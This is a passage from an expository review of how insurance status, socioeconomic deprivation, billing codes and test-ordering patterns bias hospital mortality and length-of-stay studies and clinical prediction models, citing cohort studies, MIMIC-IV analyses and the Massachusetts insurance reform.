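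The adjustment for age is hard to dispute, because hospitals record age accurately and lack of insurance cannot change it. The adjustment for comorbidity is less certain, because the codes leave out illnesses that nobody diagnosed or entered. If uninsured patients had more of these missed illnesses, the adjustment underestimated how sick they were and made the odds ratio too high.

Isazadehfar, Salamati and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance status and traumatized patients' outcomes*, found a larger change among 5,014 injured patients at a hospital in Tehran. Mortality was 2.3% in both groups, but after adjustment for age, sex, and cause and severity of injury, the odds of death were almost three times as high for the uninsured. This estimate is uncertain because only 12 uninsured patients died, and the interval ran from 1.43 to 6.21. Iran also gives special insurance to everyone admitted after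 a traffic accident, so the cause of an injury partly determines who is insured. Traffic accidents caused more than half of the injuries among insured patients but only 10% among the uninsured, whose most common injuries were stab wounds and cuts. The adjustment therefore relied on few comparable patients.

Differences between patients can also hide a link between poverty and death. Lusk, Blass and colleagues (2023), in *Neighborhood socioeconomic deprivation, healthcare access, and 30-day mortality and readmission*, studied about 1.5 million admissions of Medicare patients aged 65 or over. They measured the deprivation of small areas using data on income, housing, education and unemployment. Among patients on ventilators, those from the most deprived areas had 8% lower odds of dying within 30 days than those from the least deprived. After adjustment for age, existing illnesses and other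 patient characteristics, their odds were 34% higher. Further adjustment for local access to care and the type of hospital raised this to 42%.

A prediction model trained on these patients could therefore give deprivation a negative or positive weight, depending on its other inputs, so a developer could not interpret either weight as the effect of living in a poor area.

### Whether to adjust for how ill patients are on arrival

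Adjustment can also make a difference between insurance groups disappear. *Variation in pediatric intensive care therapies and outcomes* (2006) covered 5,749 admissions to three US children's intensive care units. A standard score based on the children's condition on arrival predicted mortality of 8.1% for uninsured children, 3.6% for publicly insured children and 3.7% for commercially insured children. Uninsured children did die at a higher rate, but mortality was similar in all three groups after adjustment for condition on arrival.

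If the intensive care units saved equally ill children equally often, about 81 of every 1,000 uninsured children would die, compared with 37 of every 1,000 commercially insured ones. The comparison adjusted for severity of illness would show no difference, despite the 44 extra deaths per 1,000 uninsured children. Whether to count those deaths as harm from lack of insurance depends on why the uninsured children arrived sicker.

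If the parents of uninsured children delayed care because they feared the bill, and a treatable infection became dangerous, then severity is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes from the estimate harm that lack of insurance caused. But if uninsured children were more often victims of serious accidents, while more of the insured children were recovering from planned operations, the difference in severity comes mostly from the type of case, and adjusting for it makes the comparison fairer. Both explanations could be true at once, and a score based on a child's physical condition cannot separate them.

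The adjusted result is most useful as evidence about care inside the unit. The pediatric researchers read it this way, and concluded that expanding insurance would be more likely to improve children's condition on arrival than the quality of their intensive care. But equal mortality could still conceal worse care for uninsured children. An insured child may have arrived gravely ill despite earlier treatment, perhaps because the disease was unusually aggressive, while an uninsured child in the same condition may have had a milder disease that nobody treated. If so, the uninsured child had the better chance of recovery. The obesity paradox involves the same kind of distortion.

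Adjusting for severity does not remove the gap in every study. In *Insurance Status and Hospital Care for Myocardial Infarction, Stroke, and Pneumonia*, Hasan, Orav and Hicks (2010) adjusted in stages, using 154,381 US hospital stays of adults under 65. For heart attacks, the odds ratio for uninsured patients compared with privately insured ones was 1.59 after adjustment for demographics and hospital type, and 1.58 after further adjustment for comorbidities and severity. For Medicaid patients, that further adjustment reduced it from 1.83 to 1.22. Hasan and colleagues consider it possible that uninsured patients had a real disadvantage unrelated to severity, or that they were sicker in ways the codes missed.

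*Association of socioeconomic deprivation with outcomes in critically ill adult patients*, the French study that used questionnaires, handles the problem better. Its researchers drew a causal diagram and fitted two models. One estimated the total effect of deprivation and left out the Charlson index and the SOFA score at admission, because deprivation might cause both. The other included them to estimate any effect that did not pass through earlier illness or severity. Readers can therefore see how much the estimate depends on including these scores. The diagram is still a judgment. The researchers treated alcohol and opiate use as confounders, although poverty might also lead to them, so they repeated the analysis without them and found similar results.

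### Studies in countries with near-universal insurance

French researchers followed 1,748 patients in eight ICUs around Paris and sorted them into five groups by education, income, housing and insurance. Poverty appeared protective before adjustment: 26.1% of patients with no deprivation died within 180 days, compared with 15.6% of a group in which everyone had a very low income. But the low-income group was younger, with a median age of 49 compared with 66. In the adjusted total-effect model, the low-income group died at 1.09 times the rate of patients with no deprivation, and the most deprived group, which included everyone without regular health insurance, died at 1.20 times that rate. Neither difference was statistically significant.

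Wang, You and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Health Insurance Status with Outcomes of Sepsis in Adult Patients*, also found no clear difference in South Korea. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. The study compared 197 patients on Medical Aid, which covers people with low incomes, with 2,329 on the ordinary national insurance. More of the Medical Aid patients (60% compared with 44%) arrived with high lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. But they got organ support about as often, and their mortality was similar, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.87. The ratio stayed close to 1 when the researchers matched each Medical Aid patient with two others who had similar recorded characteristics.

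Wang and colleagues suggest that Korea's insurance system may explain the result. Both programmes cover most sepsis treatment, and at one of the hospitals the typical Medical Aid patient paid $184, compared with $1,046 for other patients. This is plausible, but the study compared two kinds of insurance, with no uninsured group. It was also small, and the interval for its odds ratio (0.57 to 1.33) includes the 1.25 that Lyon and colleagues found in Pennsylvania. So does the interval for the most deprived group in Paris (0.73 to 1.96). These studies are consistent with universal coverage protecting poor patients, but they could easily have missed a difference as large as the American one.

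The Korean study may also have adjusted for too much. It adjusted for orders not to resuscitate, which were in place for 42% of patients who died and 5% of survivors. If poorer patients or their families agreed to such orders more readily, adjusting for the orders would hide part of the effect of poverty.

Oud (2018), in *Epidemiology, Characteristics, and Outcomes of ICU-Managed Homeless Patients*, examined 15,553 ICU admissions of homeless people in Texas and found that the patient died or went to a hospice in only 3.2% of them. Fewer than half had any recorded organ failure, while 84% had a recorded mental illness, which included alcohol and drug disorders. Patients with mental illness had much lower odds of death even after adjustment. An ICU stay for an overdose is often less deadly than one for septic shock, so mental illness in these records may partly indicate why a person was admitted.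 A model could learn to treat mental illness as a sign of lower risk, even though depression is unlikely to protect a patient with sepsis.

### Length of stay

Hospitals want to predict length of stay to plan beds, and researchers often use it to measure how ill patients are or how well a hospital works. In these studies, uninsured or deprived patients stayed longer in some settings and left sooner in others.

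| Study | Patients | Stay of uninsured or deprived patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hozayen and colleagues | US adults with endocarditis | Longer: mean of 15.5 days, compared with 12.4 for insured patients |
| Hasan and colleagues | US adults with stroke | 7% longer than privately insured patients, after adjustment |
| Hasan and colleagues | US adults with pneumonia | 4% shorter than privately insured patients, after adjustment |
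| Isazadehfar and colleagues | Injured patients in Tehran | Shorter: median of 92.5 hours, compared with 127.5 for insured patients |
| *Variation in pediatric intensive care therapies and outcomes* | Children in US intensive care | Shorter ICU stay, after adjustment |
| *Association of socioeconomic deprivation with outcomes in critically ill adult patients* | ICU patients around Paris | Shorter for the most deprived: median of 6 days in hospital, compared with 9.5 |

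One reason is that death ends a stay. Suppose all survivors in a hospital go home on day 10 and all patients who die do so on day 2. If 10 of 100 patients die, the average stay is 9.2 days. If 30 die, the average falls to 7.6 days, and the hospital looks more efficient because more patients died.

Hasan and colleagues avoided this by excluding patients who died. That makes the averages easier to interpret, but survivors are a selected group. If a disadvantage kills the frailest patients, the survivors may be unusually robust. Lusk and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why, among patients who had needed ventilators, those from the most deprived areas had 14% lower odds of an unplanned return to hospital.

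Discharge also depends on who will pay for care afterwards. Endocarditis requires four to six weeks of intravenous antibiotics. A stable patient with insurance can often finish the course at home with a visiting nurse or in a nursing facility, while an uninsured patient may have to stay in hospital for the whole course or leave without finishing it. Hozayen and colleagues found that 18.5% of uninsured patients stayed longer than 28 days, compared with 9.2% of insured patients, and 22.2% left against medical advice, compared with 5.5%. The database did not record the reasons. But an earlier study of injured patients, included in the review by Fowler and colleagues, found that uninsured patients had about four and a half times the odds of a delayed discharge once they were well enough to leave.

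In Tehran, costs may have had the opposite effect. The special insurance for traffic accidents pays the whole hospital bill, while an uninsured patient may have to pay for each extra day. The uninsured patients also had milder injuries, but their median stay was still 22 hours shorter after adjustment for injury severity and cause.

A model's predictions of length of stay therefore reflect payment and local services as well as illness. The model could forecast bed use accurately in one American hospital but get the direction of the association between lacking insurance and length of stay wrong in Tehran. Even within one hospital, a short predicted stay could mean a quick recovery, an early death or a patient who will choose to leave with an infected heart valve.

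### Deaths that hospital records miss

Many databases record only deaths in hospital, so a patient who goes home on Monday and dies on Tuesday is recorded as a survivor. This would matter little if it happened equally often in every group.

Patients who leave against medical advice can make mortality among the uninsured look lower than it is. Suppose that 5% of the endocarditis patients who left this way died within a few weeks. Counting these deaths would raise mortality by 1.1 percentage points among uninsured patients, from 9.0% to about 10.1%, and by 0.3 points among insured patients, from 9.4% to about 9.7%. Uninsured patients would then have the higher crude mortality.

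Hospice care can have the opposite effect. A dying patient with good insurance may move to a hospice, and the hospital will record a live discharge. An uninsured patient with the same illness may have nowhere else to go and may therefore die in the hospital. For this reason Harlan and colleagues, like Oud, counted discharge to a hospice as a death. They note that this measure, which combines hospital deaths and hospice discharges, agrees closely with 30-day mortality.

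Transfers between hospitals are another source of missing data. Harlan and colleagues could not find out what happened to patients who moved to another hospital. After adjustment, they estimated that 5.6% of commercially insured patients and 3.2% of uninsured patients were transferred, though their mortality results were similar when they allowed for this. The Korean study lost a much larger share, as Wang and colleagues excluded 1,667 of 4,443 sepsis patients because they had moved to another hospital. If poorer patients were transferred at a different stage of illness, the comparison among those who remained could be biased in either direction.

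Counting all deaths within a fixed period avoids most of these problems, and Lyon et al. and Lusk et al. both used 30 days. A model trained only on deaths in hospital partly predicts where people die, but developers who use MIMIC-IV can take a similar approach to these studies because the dataset includes deaths after discharge.

### Insurance recorded after admission

Patients can enroll in Medicaid while in the hospital, but this takes time, and a patient who dies within hours may never complete an application. Researchers still usually treat insurance status as if it were set before admission.

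Suppose 200 uninsured patients arrive at a hospital and 40 die in the first two days. Staff then enrol half of the remaining 160 in Medicaid. Of the 80 who enrol, 8 die later, and so do 8 of the 80 who don't. Medicaid made no difference to survival. But if the database records only each patient's final payer, it will show 8 deaths among 80 Medicaid patients (10%) and 48 among 120 uninsured patients (40%).

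Acosta, Baig and Mitra (2024), in *The role of race and insurance in trauma patients' mortality*, looked for this bias among 70,381 US patients with injuries that put them at extreme risk of death. Overall, insured patients had 34% lower odds of dying in hospital. The odds were 7% lower among patients who stayed less than two days, which was not statistically significant, and 17% lower among those who stayed longer. The overall figure is larger than both because patients with short stays were much more likely to die (74% compared with 17%) and more likely to be uninsured (25% compared with 14%). Late enrolment would produce this pattern, though uninsured patients may also have had deadlier injuries.

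Splitting patients by length of stay doesn't fully solve the problem, because death often cuts a stay short. Using each patient's insurance on arrival would be better. Researchers could also start counting deaths on, for example, the third day and group patients by their insurance at that point.

Many of the other results could contain some of this bias. Hozayen and colleagues used the payer at discharge, Lyon and colleagues also relied on discharge data, and Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their Medicaid patients had arrived uninsured. The bias may not always make the uninsured look worse. Hospitals gain the most from enrolling patients with long, expensive stays, so they may move some of the sickest survivors of the first few days into the Medicaid group.

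A late insurance entry can give a prediction model information that would not be available when the prediction is made. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict death from first-day data but takes insurance status from the final bill. "Medicaid" then partly means that the patient lived long enough to enrol. The model will look accurate on held-back patients from the same database because their entries have the same flaw. If the model were used on the first day of a stay, some patients who would later enrol in Medicaid would still be listed as "Self-pay", and the model would overestimate their risk.

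### What cohort studies cannot settle

A simple sensitivity analysis shows how little hidden confounding the Pennsylvania result could withstand. It assumes that insurance has no effect on death and that frailty, which the records lack, doubles the risk. If 50% of uninsured patients and 20% of otherwise similar insured patients were frail, their risks would be 1.5 and 1.2 times that of a patient who was not frail. The risk ratio would be 1.25, the same as the adjusted odds ratio (the two measures are almost equal when deaths are this rare). A difference in frailty that large seems unlikely, but 25% compared with 20% would produce a ratio of 1.04, the lower end of the confidence interval, so even a small imbalance could leave the result statistically uncertain.

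The same arithmetic applies if the unrecorded factor is late arrival. But if people arrived late because they lacked insurance, the ratio of 1.25 would measure real harm. Lyon and colleagues' data fit both explanations, but insurance would save lives only if lacking it caused the delay.

Illness can also determine who has insurance. In the general population, *The Association between Health Insurance and All-Cause, Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer* reports 21% higher mortality among people with public insurance than among people with none, even after adjustment for health, behaviour and social position. Public insurance probably does not cause the extra deaths. A likelier explanation is that disability and serious illness help people qualify for it, and that the adjustment only partly accounted for this. Findings of lower mortality among insured people deserve the same suspicion, because confounding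 can affect them too.

Fowler and colleagues found no eligible randomized trials of insurance for critically ill patients and doubted that anyone would run one. Policy changes offer another kind of comparison. A reform in Massachusetts reduced the share of ICU patients without insurance, but HealthDay (2013) reported no significant change in mortality among ICU patients.

Cohort studies give better support for including insurance status in prediction models. In several large American datasets, uninsured patients died more often than their age and recorded illnesses would predict, so a model that omits insurance may underestimate their risk. How much insurance status improves predictions depends on the disease, when staff recorded the payer and how the local system pays for care.

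## Studies of how diagnosis codes and test orders enter the record

Most cohort studies adjust for comorbidities using the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign for billing. In several large datasets, patients with a code for diabetes or high blood pressure were less likely to die than similar patients without one. If the codes were an accurate list of each patient's illnesses, the patients with these codes would usually be somewhat more likely to die.

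### Chronic illnesses that appear to protect patients

*The impact of paradoxical comorbidities on risk-adjusted mortality of Medicare beneficiaries* (Vaughan-Sarrazin, Lu and Cram, 2011) describes two early studies of this pattern. In 1988, Jencks, Williams and Kay found that patients with a secondary diagnosis of diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia, angina or certain heart rhythm disorders were less likely to die within 30 days than patients without these diagnoses. In 1992, Iezzoni and colleagues studied patients admitted for stroke, pneumonia, heart attack or heart failure, and found odds ratios for death between 0.37 and 0.70 for many chronic conditions, including type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure.

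*Effect of the Diagnosis of Inflammatory Bowel Disease on Risk-Adjusted Mortality* reports that the 1988 team attributed its finding to the underreporting of chronic conditions. The paper itself found lower mortality among pneumonia patients who had Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. If a patient with diabetes recovers from pneumonia in four days, the file is short and the coder will probably list the diabetes. If the patient dies after shock, kidney failure and two weeks on a ventilator, the file contains many acute conditions, and the coder may enter those and leave the diabetes out.

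A hypothetical hospital with 2,000 patients shows how strong this effect can be. In this example, diabetes raises mortality from 10% to 12%, but coders list diabetes for 90% of the diabetic patients who survive and only 50% of those who die.

| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with diabetes | 500 | 60 | 12.0% |
| Patients without diabetes | 1,500 | 150 | 10.0% |
| Patients with a diabetes code | 426 | 30 | 7.0% |
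| Patients without a diabetes code | 1,574 | 180 | 11.4% |

The true odds ratio for diabetes is 1.23, but the odds ratio calculated from the codes is 0.59, within the range in the 1992 study. The link is spurious because the patient's final illness affects what the coder writes down, not because of a confounder. A model that treats diabetes as protective would pass the usual test, since held-back patients from the same hospital would show the same pattern.

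Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is selection, since patients with a known chronic illness may get treatment at an earlier stage of heart disease, and surgeons may operate only on the healthier ones. Dementia, for example, was associated with more deaths after a heart attack but fewer after coronary bypass surgery, perhaps because surgeons rarely operate on people with severe dementia. The other is that some of these conditions are signs of strength in a hospital patient. A badly failing heart cannot produce high blood pressure, and a patient wasting away from cancer is seldom obese.

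The explanations have different consequences for a prediction model. If high blood pressure is a sign that the heart still pumps well, the association should hold in other hospitals, although raising a patient's blood pressure would not strengthen the heart. If the association comes from coders' habits, it could disappear when a hospital changes its billing software. All three could apply to the same code, and researchers cannot distinguish them using the codes alone.

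*Sleep apnea is associated with reduced in-hospital mortality* (2025) reports the same pattern in patients with acute heart disease who also had a code for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. These patients had fewer codes for heart attack and shock than matched patients. They may have been less ill, or doctors treating a patient in shock may have had no reason to record a sleep disorder. *Unpacking the Obesity Paradox in Lung Cancer* compares US lung cancer admissions with and without an obesity code, and warns that the code does not measure body fat.

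### Whether to keep these codes in a risk model

Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues also tested how much such codes matter, using data on about 2.7 million heart attack admissions and 2.0 million bypass operations among Medicare patients aged 65 and over from 1994 to 2005. They sorted comorbidities by whether each was associated with more or fewer deaths within 30 days. For heart attack patients, ten conditions looked protective, including high blood pressure, diabetes, obesity, depression and drug abuse.

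They then estimated how far the odds of death after a heart attack had fallen over the period. The fall was 21% when the model included the apparently protective conditions and 29% when it left them out. For bypass surgery, the figures were 27% and 36%. (The study's abstract states this comparison the wrong way round.)

The gap arises because the share of heart attack patients with at least one of these codes rose from 63% to 78%. If the codes lower predicted risk in a model, later patients have a lower expected risk, and part of the fall in deaths appears to come from healthier patients instead of better care. But much of the increase in codes probably came from changes in coding and diagnosis. Recorded high blood pressure among heart attack patients rose by nearly half, from 39.8% to 58.9%, while Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues cite a rise of only 10% among Americans aged 60 and over between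 1988 and 2004.

Leaving out the protective codes can also give a wrong answer. The share of heart attack patients with recorded kidney failure, which was associated with more deaths, rose from 4.5% to 10.3%. If more thorough coding caused part of that rise, the later patients would look sicker than they were, and the model without the protective codes would exaggerate the improvement in care.

Some of the associations also changed over time. After adjustment, heart attack patients with a diabetes code were more likely to die than those without one in 1994–95, but less likely by 2004–05. A model trained on the earlier records would have had the wrong sign for diabetes ten years later, even though the country and billing system were the same.

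Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues found no standard way to handle these conditions. Some analysts add diagnoses from earlier visits to the codes from the current stay. This reduces the coding bias, because a doctor who recorded diabetes last year did not know whether the patient would die this year, but it doesn't help with patients who had no earlier visits.

### Illnesses that nobody diagnosed

A coder can enter an illness only if a clinician found it, so a code for a chronic illness is also evidence that the patient has seen a doctor. This can make the illness look protective even if the coders make no mistakes.

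Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with high blood pressure and 1,000 without it. Half of those with high blood pressure have a regular doctor who diagnosed and treated it, and 8% of them die. The other half have never had a check-up, and 14% of them die. Among patients with normal blood pressure, 10% die. Mortality is therefore higher among patients with high blood pressure (11%) than among those without it (10%). But only the 500 diagnosed patients have a diagnosis code for high blood pressure, so in the records mortality is 8% among patients with the code and 11.3% among those without it.

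Access to a doctor is a hidden confounder in this example because it makes the code more likely and death less likely. The code therefore acts as a proxy for regular care, and a model trained on these records would underestimate the risk of the 500 undiagnosed patients, who are the most likely to be poor or uninsured.

Checking diagnosis codes against medical charts can correct omissions by coders but not by doctors, because an illness that no doctor had found would be missing from both. *A comparison of comorbidities obtained from hospital administrative data and medical charts* checked the codes of older pneumonia patients in Singapore against a research nurse's chart review. Most comorbidities were less common in the codes than in the nurse's review, although the nurse and the coders had worked from the same charts.

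The time of admission may also affect which diagnoses are recorded. Lloyd, Deeny and Steventon (2018), in *Weekend admissions may be associated with poorer recording of long-term comorbidities*, studied emergency admissions because many researchers have used diagnosis codes to investigate whether patients admitted at weekends die more often. If staff record fewer long-term illnesses at weekends, weekend patients look healthier than they are, and adjusting for the codes overstates the danger of weekend care.

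### Codes that coders assign after the outcome

Hospitals finalize diagnosis codes only after the patient has left or died, so the codes can reveal the outcome a model is meant to predict. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much they reveal in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*. They took 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, of which 2.0% ended in death, and trained three types of model to predict death in hospital from the codes alone, without age, vital signs or laboratory results. On later admissions of patients who were not in the training data, the models had AUCs of 0.976, 0.971 and 0.973, which are higher than those of published models that used many more kinds of data from the same database.

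The most influential codes explain this success. In the simplest model, the odds ratio for death was 220 for cardiac arrest, 113 for brain death and 98 for palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of cure. A do-not-resuscitate order was among the strongest predictors in the other two models. A doctor making a forecast on the first day cannot use these codes, because most of the events have not happened yet.

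A superficial injury of the cornea was also the 17th most important feature in one of the models. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document such a minor injury mainly when a patient is stable, so the code indicates a low risk of death. Chronic illnesses may look protective for the same reason.

This flaw is called label leakage because information about the label, the outcome to be predicted, leaks into the model's inputs. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies based on MIMIC databases. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome of the current admission, 37 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that same admission, although the database's documentation explains that coders assign them after discharge. The review did not measure how much these codes inflated each model's performance. Using only a diabetes code would inflate it much less than using a cardiac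 arrest code. Still, a high AUC from one of these 37 studies is poor evidence that the model would work in clinical use.

Iezzoni, Ash and Shwartz (1998) compared ways of scoring how ill bypass patients were and found that scores based on diagnosis codes predicted death better than scores based on clinical measurements. They noted, however, that the codes included life-threatening conditions that arose late in the stay, possibly as complications of care. If a hospital's mistake causes a fatal cardiac arrest, a code-based score rates the patient as having been very ill, and the death looks less like the hospital's fault.

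Leakage and confounding have different causes and need different remedies. In the earlier creatinine example, late arrival came before both the measurement and the death, and the model's forecasts stayed accurate in Hospital A. A model that depends on leaked codes fails on its first day of use, even in the hospital that supplied its training data, because coders have not yet assigned the codes. Developers can prevent leakage by using only what was in the record at the moment of prediction. That restriction would not remove the confounding in the creatinine example, because it still allows a creatinine result from the day of admission.

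The rule is hard to apply to diagnosis codes. Many US codes have a flag that shows whether the condition was present on admission, but coders assign the flag after they assign the code, and it does not show that anyone knew of the condition on the first day. For example, doctors may not find a cancer that was present on admission until a week later.

Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to fix the time of prediction in advance and to use the time the record system stored each item. They also suggest using codes from earlier admissions or a dated list of the patient's current problems, though MIMIC-IV does not include such a list. Codes from earlier admissions still depend on access to care, because a patient who could not afford it may have no earlier codes.

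### What the ordering of a test reveals

Laboratory results have reliable timestamps and rarely depend on a coder's judgment. But doctors order tests because of what they see and suspect, and they record only part of this. The doctor's impression is a hidden confounder because it reflects how ill the patient is and also determines which measurements exist.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined whether the presence of a test in a patient's record, whatever the result, was associated with survival three years later. They studied all 669,452 patients whom two large Boston hospitals treated, in clinics or on wards, in one year from 2005 to 2006. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found an association for 233 of 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. Blood gas tests, which doctors often order for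 people struggling to breathe, had some of the strongest associations. For the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others that the hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups, patients who had the test were more likely to live.

The timing of a test was also informative. The white blood cell count rises in many infections and can fall in bone marrow disease, so an abnormal result should be a bad sign.

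| White blood cell test | Three-year survival |
|---|---|
| Normal result, ordered at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low result, ordered at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high result, ordered at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal result, less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low result, at least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
| Abnormally high result, at least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

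Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am unless they are worried about a patient. Early-morning tests are also more common among hospital inpatients, but Agniel and colleagues found that this explained only part of the difference in survival between patients tested at that hour and patients tested during the day.

They then compared the timing of tests with their results as predictors, using patients who had taken the same test at least twice. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test. Timing or the result improved a forecast based on age, sex and race for 174 of 210 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of those.

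These comparisons used one type of test at a time, in models that left out diagnoses and treatment, so they do not show that orders are more informative than results in a full prediction model. Agniel and colleagues say they kept the models simple on purpose. For 127 of the 210 tests, the best model used both timing and results. Timing may also be predictive partly for biological reasons, because certain blood measurements rise and fall over the day.

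A 2026 preprint comes closer to current practice. Its researchers trained models on many tests together, using data from 305,732 MIMIC-IV admissions. For predicting death in hospital, a model with laboratory results and vital signs had an AUC of 0.932, and a model with only the patterns of test orders had an AUC of 0.905. Combining the two gave 0.934, so the orders added almost nothing to the prediction beyond the laboratory results and vital signs. When many measurements are available, they seem to contain most of the predictive information in the orders. The model with results may also have used the orders indirectly, because a test that nobody ordered has no result.

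The MIMIC-IV comparison included 1,088 deaths in the test data, so its AUCs are fairly precise. The same team also had data from an emergency department elsewhere, but only 77 of its 11,792 test visits ended in death, too few for a close comparison. Even with 100 deaths among Black patients in the MIMIC-IV test data, the 95% confidence interval for the orders-only model's AUC ran from 0.898 to 0.951, about twice as wide as the gap between the two models' AUCs.

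The preprint also reports that order patterns predicted death just as well among patients with a Charlson index of zero, and concludes that chronic disease does not explain their predictive value. However, the index was zero in 84% of the test admissions, and only 6.4% of all admissions had recorded diabetes, compared with about a quarter of the Medicare heart attack patients in the study by Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues. The Medicare patients were older and had heart disease, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many patients with an index of zero had chronic illnesses that were missing from the data, which weakens the evidence for the preprint's conclusion.

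Test-ordering patterns can also distort a study before any modelling begins, because researchers often keep only patients with enough data to analyse. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia and graded their health on the scale anaesthetists use. Patients in class 4, who have severe, life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients in class 1. Requiring a minimum number of results would therefore remove mostly healthy people. It could also remove sick people who rarely saw a doctor, and the remaining patients would represent neither group well.

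### Whether similar patients get the same tests

Staff may order fewer tests when a patient cannot describe symptoms in English, or when they expect nobody to pay. Two equally ill patients could then have different records, so order patterns may not be a fair proxy for illness.

Teotia, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Variation in monitoring*, looked for such differences in the glucose tests of 24,927 MIMIC-IV patients with sepsis. Staff need to check blood glucose repeatedly because severe illness often raises it and insulin treatment can make it dangerously low. The researchers compared patients by race and ethnicity, sex and English proficiency, adjusting for factors such as illness severity and treatment with insulin and steroids.

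On the first day in the ICU, the odds of having a test did not differ significantly between groups. Compared with White patients, the odds ratio was 1.00 for Black patients and 1.05 for Hispanic patients. Over the whole stay, Hispanic patients had 11% more tests per day than White patients, and Black patients had 6% more. Patients who were proficient in English had 8% more tests per day than those who were not.

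These results do not support the simple explanation that staff neglect minority patients. Recorded diabetes was more common among Black (18.6%) and Hispanic (17.9%) patients than among White patients (11.4%), and diabetic patients need more glucose tests. If the codes missed some diabetes, or failed to distinguish mild from severe cases, the adjustment would not fully account for this difference in need. The lower rate among patients with limited English is harder to explain by medical need, and a language barrier is a plausible cause. But an 8% difference is small, about two tests over five days for a patient who would otherwise have five a day.

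Glucose testing may also be unlikely to show large differences, because it is cheap and quick and many ICUs do it on a schedule. Staff have more discretion over scans or unusual blood tests, so unequal treatment could be greater there. Teotia and colleagues did not compare patients by insurance or income, so their study does not show whether poorer patients get fewer tests.

Unequal testing matters because developers commonly treat a missing result as normal, as the SOFA rules do. This is often reasonable, since doctors tend to skip tests they expect to be normal, but it is misleading if staff skipped the test for another reason. Teotia and colleagues cite a 2017 review in which 49 of 107 studies of risk models built on health records did not mention missing data.

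### Whether models should use order patterns

Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers should model these patterns explicitly instead of treating them as noise. An order at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience and examination of the patient, which may appear nowhere else in the data. This is a good argument for forecasts in the same hospital, because a hidden confounder does less damage when the data contain a proxy for it, and test orders are a proxy for the doctor's concern.

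Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021) tested the benefit directly in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* by training pairs of models on ICU records. One model in each pair used only the measurements, and the other also used yes-or-no entries for whether staff had taken each measurement in a given hour.

| Outcome | AUC with measurements only | AUC with yes-or-no entries added |
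|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.830 | 0.842 |
| Length of stay, split at three days | 0.737 | 0.814 |
| Sepsis at any time, judged from the whole stay | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Sepsis, predicted every hour | 0.766 | 0.757 |

The extra entries helped most in predicting length of stay, which depends heavily on how a hospital organizes care. They did not help with hourly sepsis predictions, the task most similar to an alarm used in practice. The small drop in AUC could be due to chance, but the model with the extra entries also raised more false alarms. It did detect some cases earlier.

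Much of the contrast between the two sepsis tasks probably arises because a model given data from the whole stay has access to the tests that doctors ordered once they suspected sepsis. The sepsis label itself depended partly on orders for blood cultures and antibiotics, so the model could do well by detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis, and its alarms would then give those doctors little new information.

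The evidence on whether order patterns transfer to other hospitals is mixed. Singh and colleagues trained their sepsis models in one hospital system and tested them in another, and the yes-or-no entries still improved the predictions from whole stays. But they also describe a 2019 competition in which many teams' sepsis models did much worse at a hospital system the teams had never seen. Models with elaborate versions of these features lost more accuracy than models with simple versions or none. The competing models differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that detailed order patterns are specific to a hospital.

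Removing the patterns also has drawbacks and is difficult to do completely. If a developer deletes the times and the yes-or-no entries but fills in every missing result with the same value, a flexible model can still learn to treat that value as "not tested". Deleting the entries could also hide that a patient's low predicted risk is based on almost no measurements.

For poor patients, the strongest objection concerns the interval between tests. In the Boston data, patients who had gone at least a year without a white blood cell test mostly did well, even if the new result was abnormal. The two hospitals' patients probably included many healthy people who had not needed the test. If an uninsured man falls ill because he skipped two years of check-ups, his interval may be just as long, but it reflects a lack of care. A model that learned from the first group would lower his predicted risk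 because of that interval.

Order patterns are therefore reasonable inputs to a model for planning beds in the hospital that supplied the data, as long as staff retrain it when ordering habits change. For a bedside alarm, developers should first show that the model does clearly better than one trained on orders alone. They should also compare calibration between patients with and without a history of regular care, though MIMIC-IV users can only roughly identify who had regular care, from earlier admissions and clinic measurements.

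## Natural experiments and lotteries that changed people's insurance

Better records would remove some of these distortions, but they would not show how the same people would have fared with different insurance. Natural experiments come closer, because a new law, a birthday or a lottery changes some people's insurance for reasons unrelated to their health. If the people affected are otherwise like those unaffected, including in income, frailty and other characteristics missing from the records, a later difference in deaths is an effect of insurance. If a cohort study finds a larger difference, the excess reflects other differences between insured and uninsured people.

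### The Massachusetts reform and deaths in the ICU

In 2006 Massachusetts passed a law that gave nearly all its residents insurance. A team led by University of Pennsylvania researchers studied ICU patients aged 18 to 64. The share without insurance fell from 9.3% to 5.1%, as Penn Today reports. The researchers compared the trend in hospital mortality in Massachusetts with trends in New York, Washington, Nebraska and North Carolina, which had no such reform. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between states, such as a poorer population, and changes that affect all of them equally, such as a new drug. It fails if the states would have had different trends without the reform.

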